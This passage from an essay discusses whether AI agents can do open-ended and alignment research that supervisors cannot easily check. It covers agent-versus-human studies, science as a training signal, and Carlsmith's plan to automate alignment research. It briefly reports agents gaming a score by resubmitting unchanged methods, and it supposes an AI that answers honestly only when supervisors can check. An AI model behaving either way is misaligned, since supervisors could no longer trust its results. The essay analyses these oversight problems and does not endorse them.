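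The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On the seven faults they worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly luck. The monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

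The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had no score to improve. Researchers gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering without help but had made little progress on the questions. A second model, working with different software, failed in the same way.

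Two papers are a small sample, and the authors may have been unfair to approaches unlike their own. The studies also set tasks too different for us to attribute the difference in results to the scoring alone. Still, they suggest that we can predict little about how an AI agent will do on an open question from its success at raising a numerical score. The original authors could judge the papers without an answer key because they understood the subject better than the agents did. A supervisor who knows less than the system would not have that advantage.

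### Has science already solved the problem?

The history of science encourages some AI safety researchers. Nobody in 1800 could look up whether heat was a substance, but physicists eventually found out that it was not. If people have repeatedly discovered truths that no one could verify beforehand, perhaps developers can train AI systems to do the same.

On this view, science has several ways of rewarding people for finding the truth. One is to reward ideas that predict experimental results or solve practical problems. Another is peer review, which resembles training a model to satisfy a judge, as in debate. People who care about a problem may also work on it for years and share even their failures. A developer might imitate this by letting a model think about a question for a very long time and then training it to reach the same conclusion quickly. Finally, markets reward ideas before anyone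 knows whether they work, because investors expect to profit if they do. Developers could similarly train one model to make forecasts and reward another for arguments that change them. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a version of this in 2020 called market making.

This argument does not require every claim to be testable now, because forecasts can link present rewards to future results. Its supporters admit that peer review is a weak point, since scientists can learn to produce results that reviewers like. Critics add that science depends heavily on honest people, and that some researchers have published invented data for years before anyone noticed. Nobody knows how to give an AI system a conscientious scientist's good faith, or how to be sure that a system has it. The argument is weaker still in philosophy, where experiments and markets offer little help.

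AI systems that are rewarded only according to one another's judgements could settle on a consistent but false picture of the world, much as air thermometers would still agree if someone squared all their readings. One reply is that a few testable claims might be enough to prevent this. If experiments settled those claims and the results affected the rewards, a false picture should be harder to maintain. The researcher who suggested this had not yet tested it, even in a simulation. It seems plausible as long as the testable claims are closely connected to the others and the systems can't predict which ones someone will test. Otherwise, the systems could learn to be accurate only about the claims that get tested.

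Dwarkesh thinks science provides a much poorer training signal than people assume. Ancient Athenians rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun because they saw no yearly shift in the positions of the stars. The stars do appear to shift, but nobody measured it until 1838. In 1543 Copernicus's theory made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's, so a training process that rewarded accuracy would have favoured the wrong theory. Copernicus's theory implied that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which Galileo saw in 1610, but so did Tycho Brahe's Earth-centred system. Dwarkesh also cites Mercury and Prout's hypothesis, where people could not tell for decades which line of research would succeed. He concludes that developers cannot easily train AI systems to make large conceptual breakthroughs, and that a society of AI scientists would need some members who stubbornly pursue unfashionable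 ideas.

Dwarkesh is persuasive about large theories, but scientists settle many smaller questions quickly. OPERA's physicists found their loose cable within months, and Chadwick needed only a few days in Vienna. Developers could reward AI systems for results of this kind without knowing which grand theory scientists will eventually accept. As Dwarkesh says, astronomers made progress long before 1838 by using judgement that nobody has managed to write down as a rule. People might still recognise good judgement in an AI system, though they would struggle to turn it into a score.

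Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it. In some fields they only need to see whether a number has improved, as Chen and colleagues did. In what he calls normal science, they also have to interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation by its further predictions. Conceptual research allows neither check. The distinction depends on the available evidence, not on how original the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, was a conceptual breakthrough that physicists could test.

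Much alignment research is normal science on this account, and Carlsmith thinks it is easier than most. Researchers can run experiments at computer speed and examine the inside of a model far more easily than neuroscientists can examine a brain. He therefore proposes automating this research first and using it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. The plan is not circular, because people can build a system that does philosophy without first solving philosophical problems, just as they could build one that does physics without being physicists.

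The plan relies on the same auxiliary assumption as before, that methods which pass their tests on checkable questions will also work on the others. An AI system, unlike a planet, may respond to being tested, so it could answer honestly only when its supervisors can check. Carlsmith accepts that the plan could fail for this reason, or because experts already disagree about which alignment research is good. But supervisors would only have to recognise work that matches the best human researchers' work, not find the truth at once, and he thinks philosophers often agree about which arguments are good even when they disagree about the conclusions.
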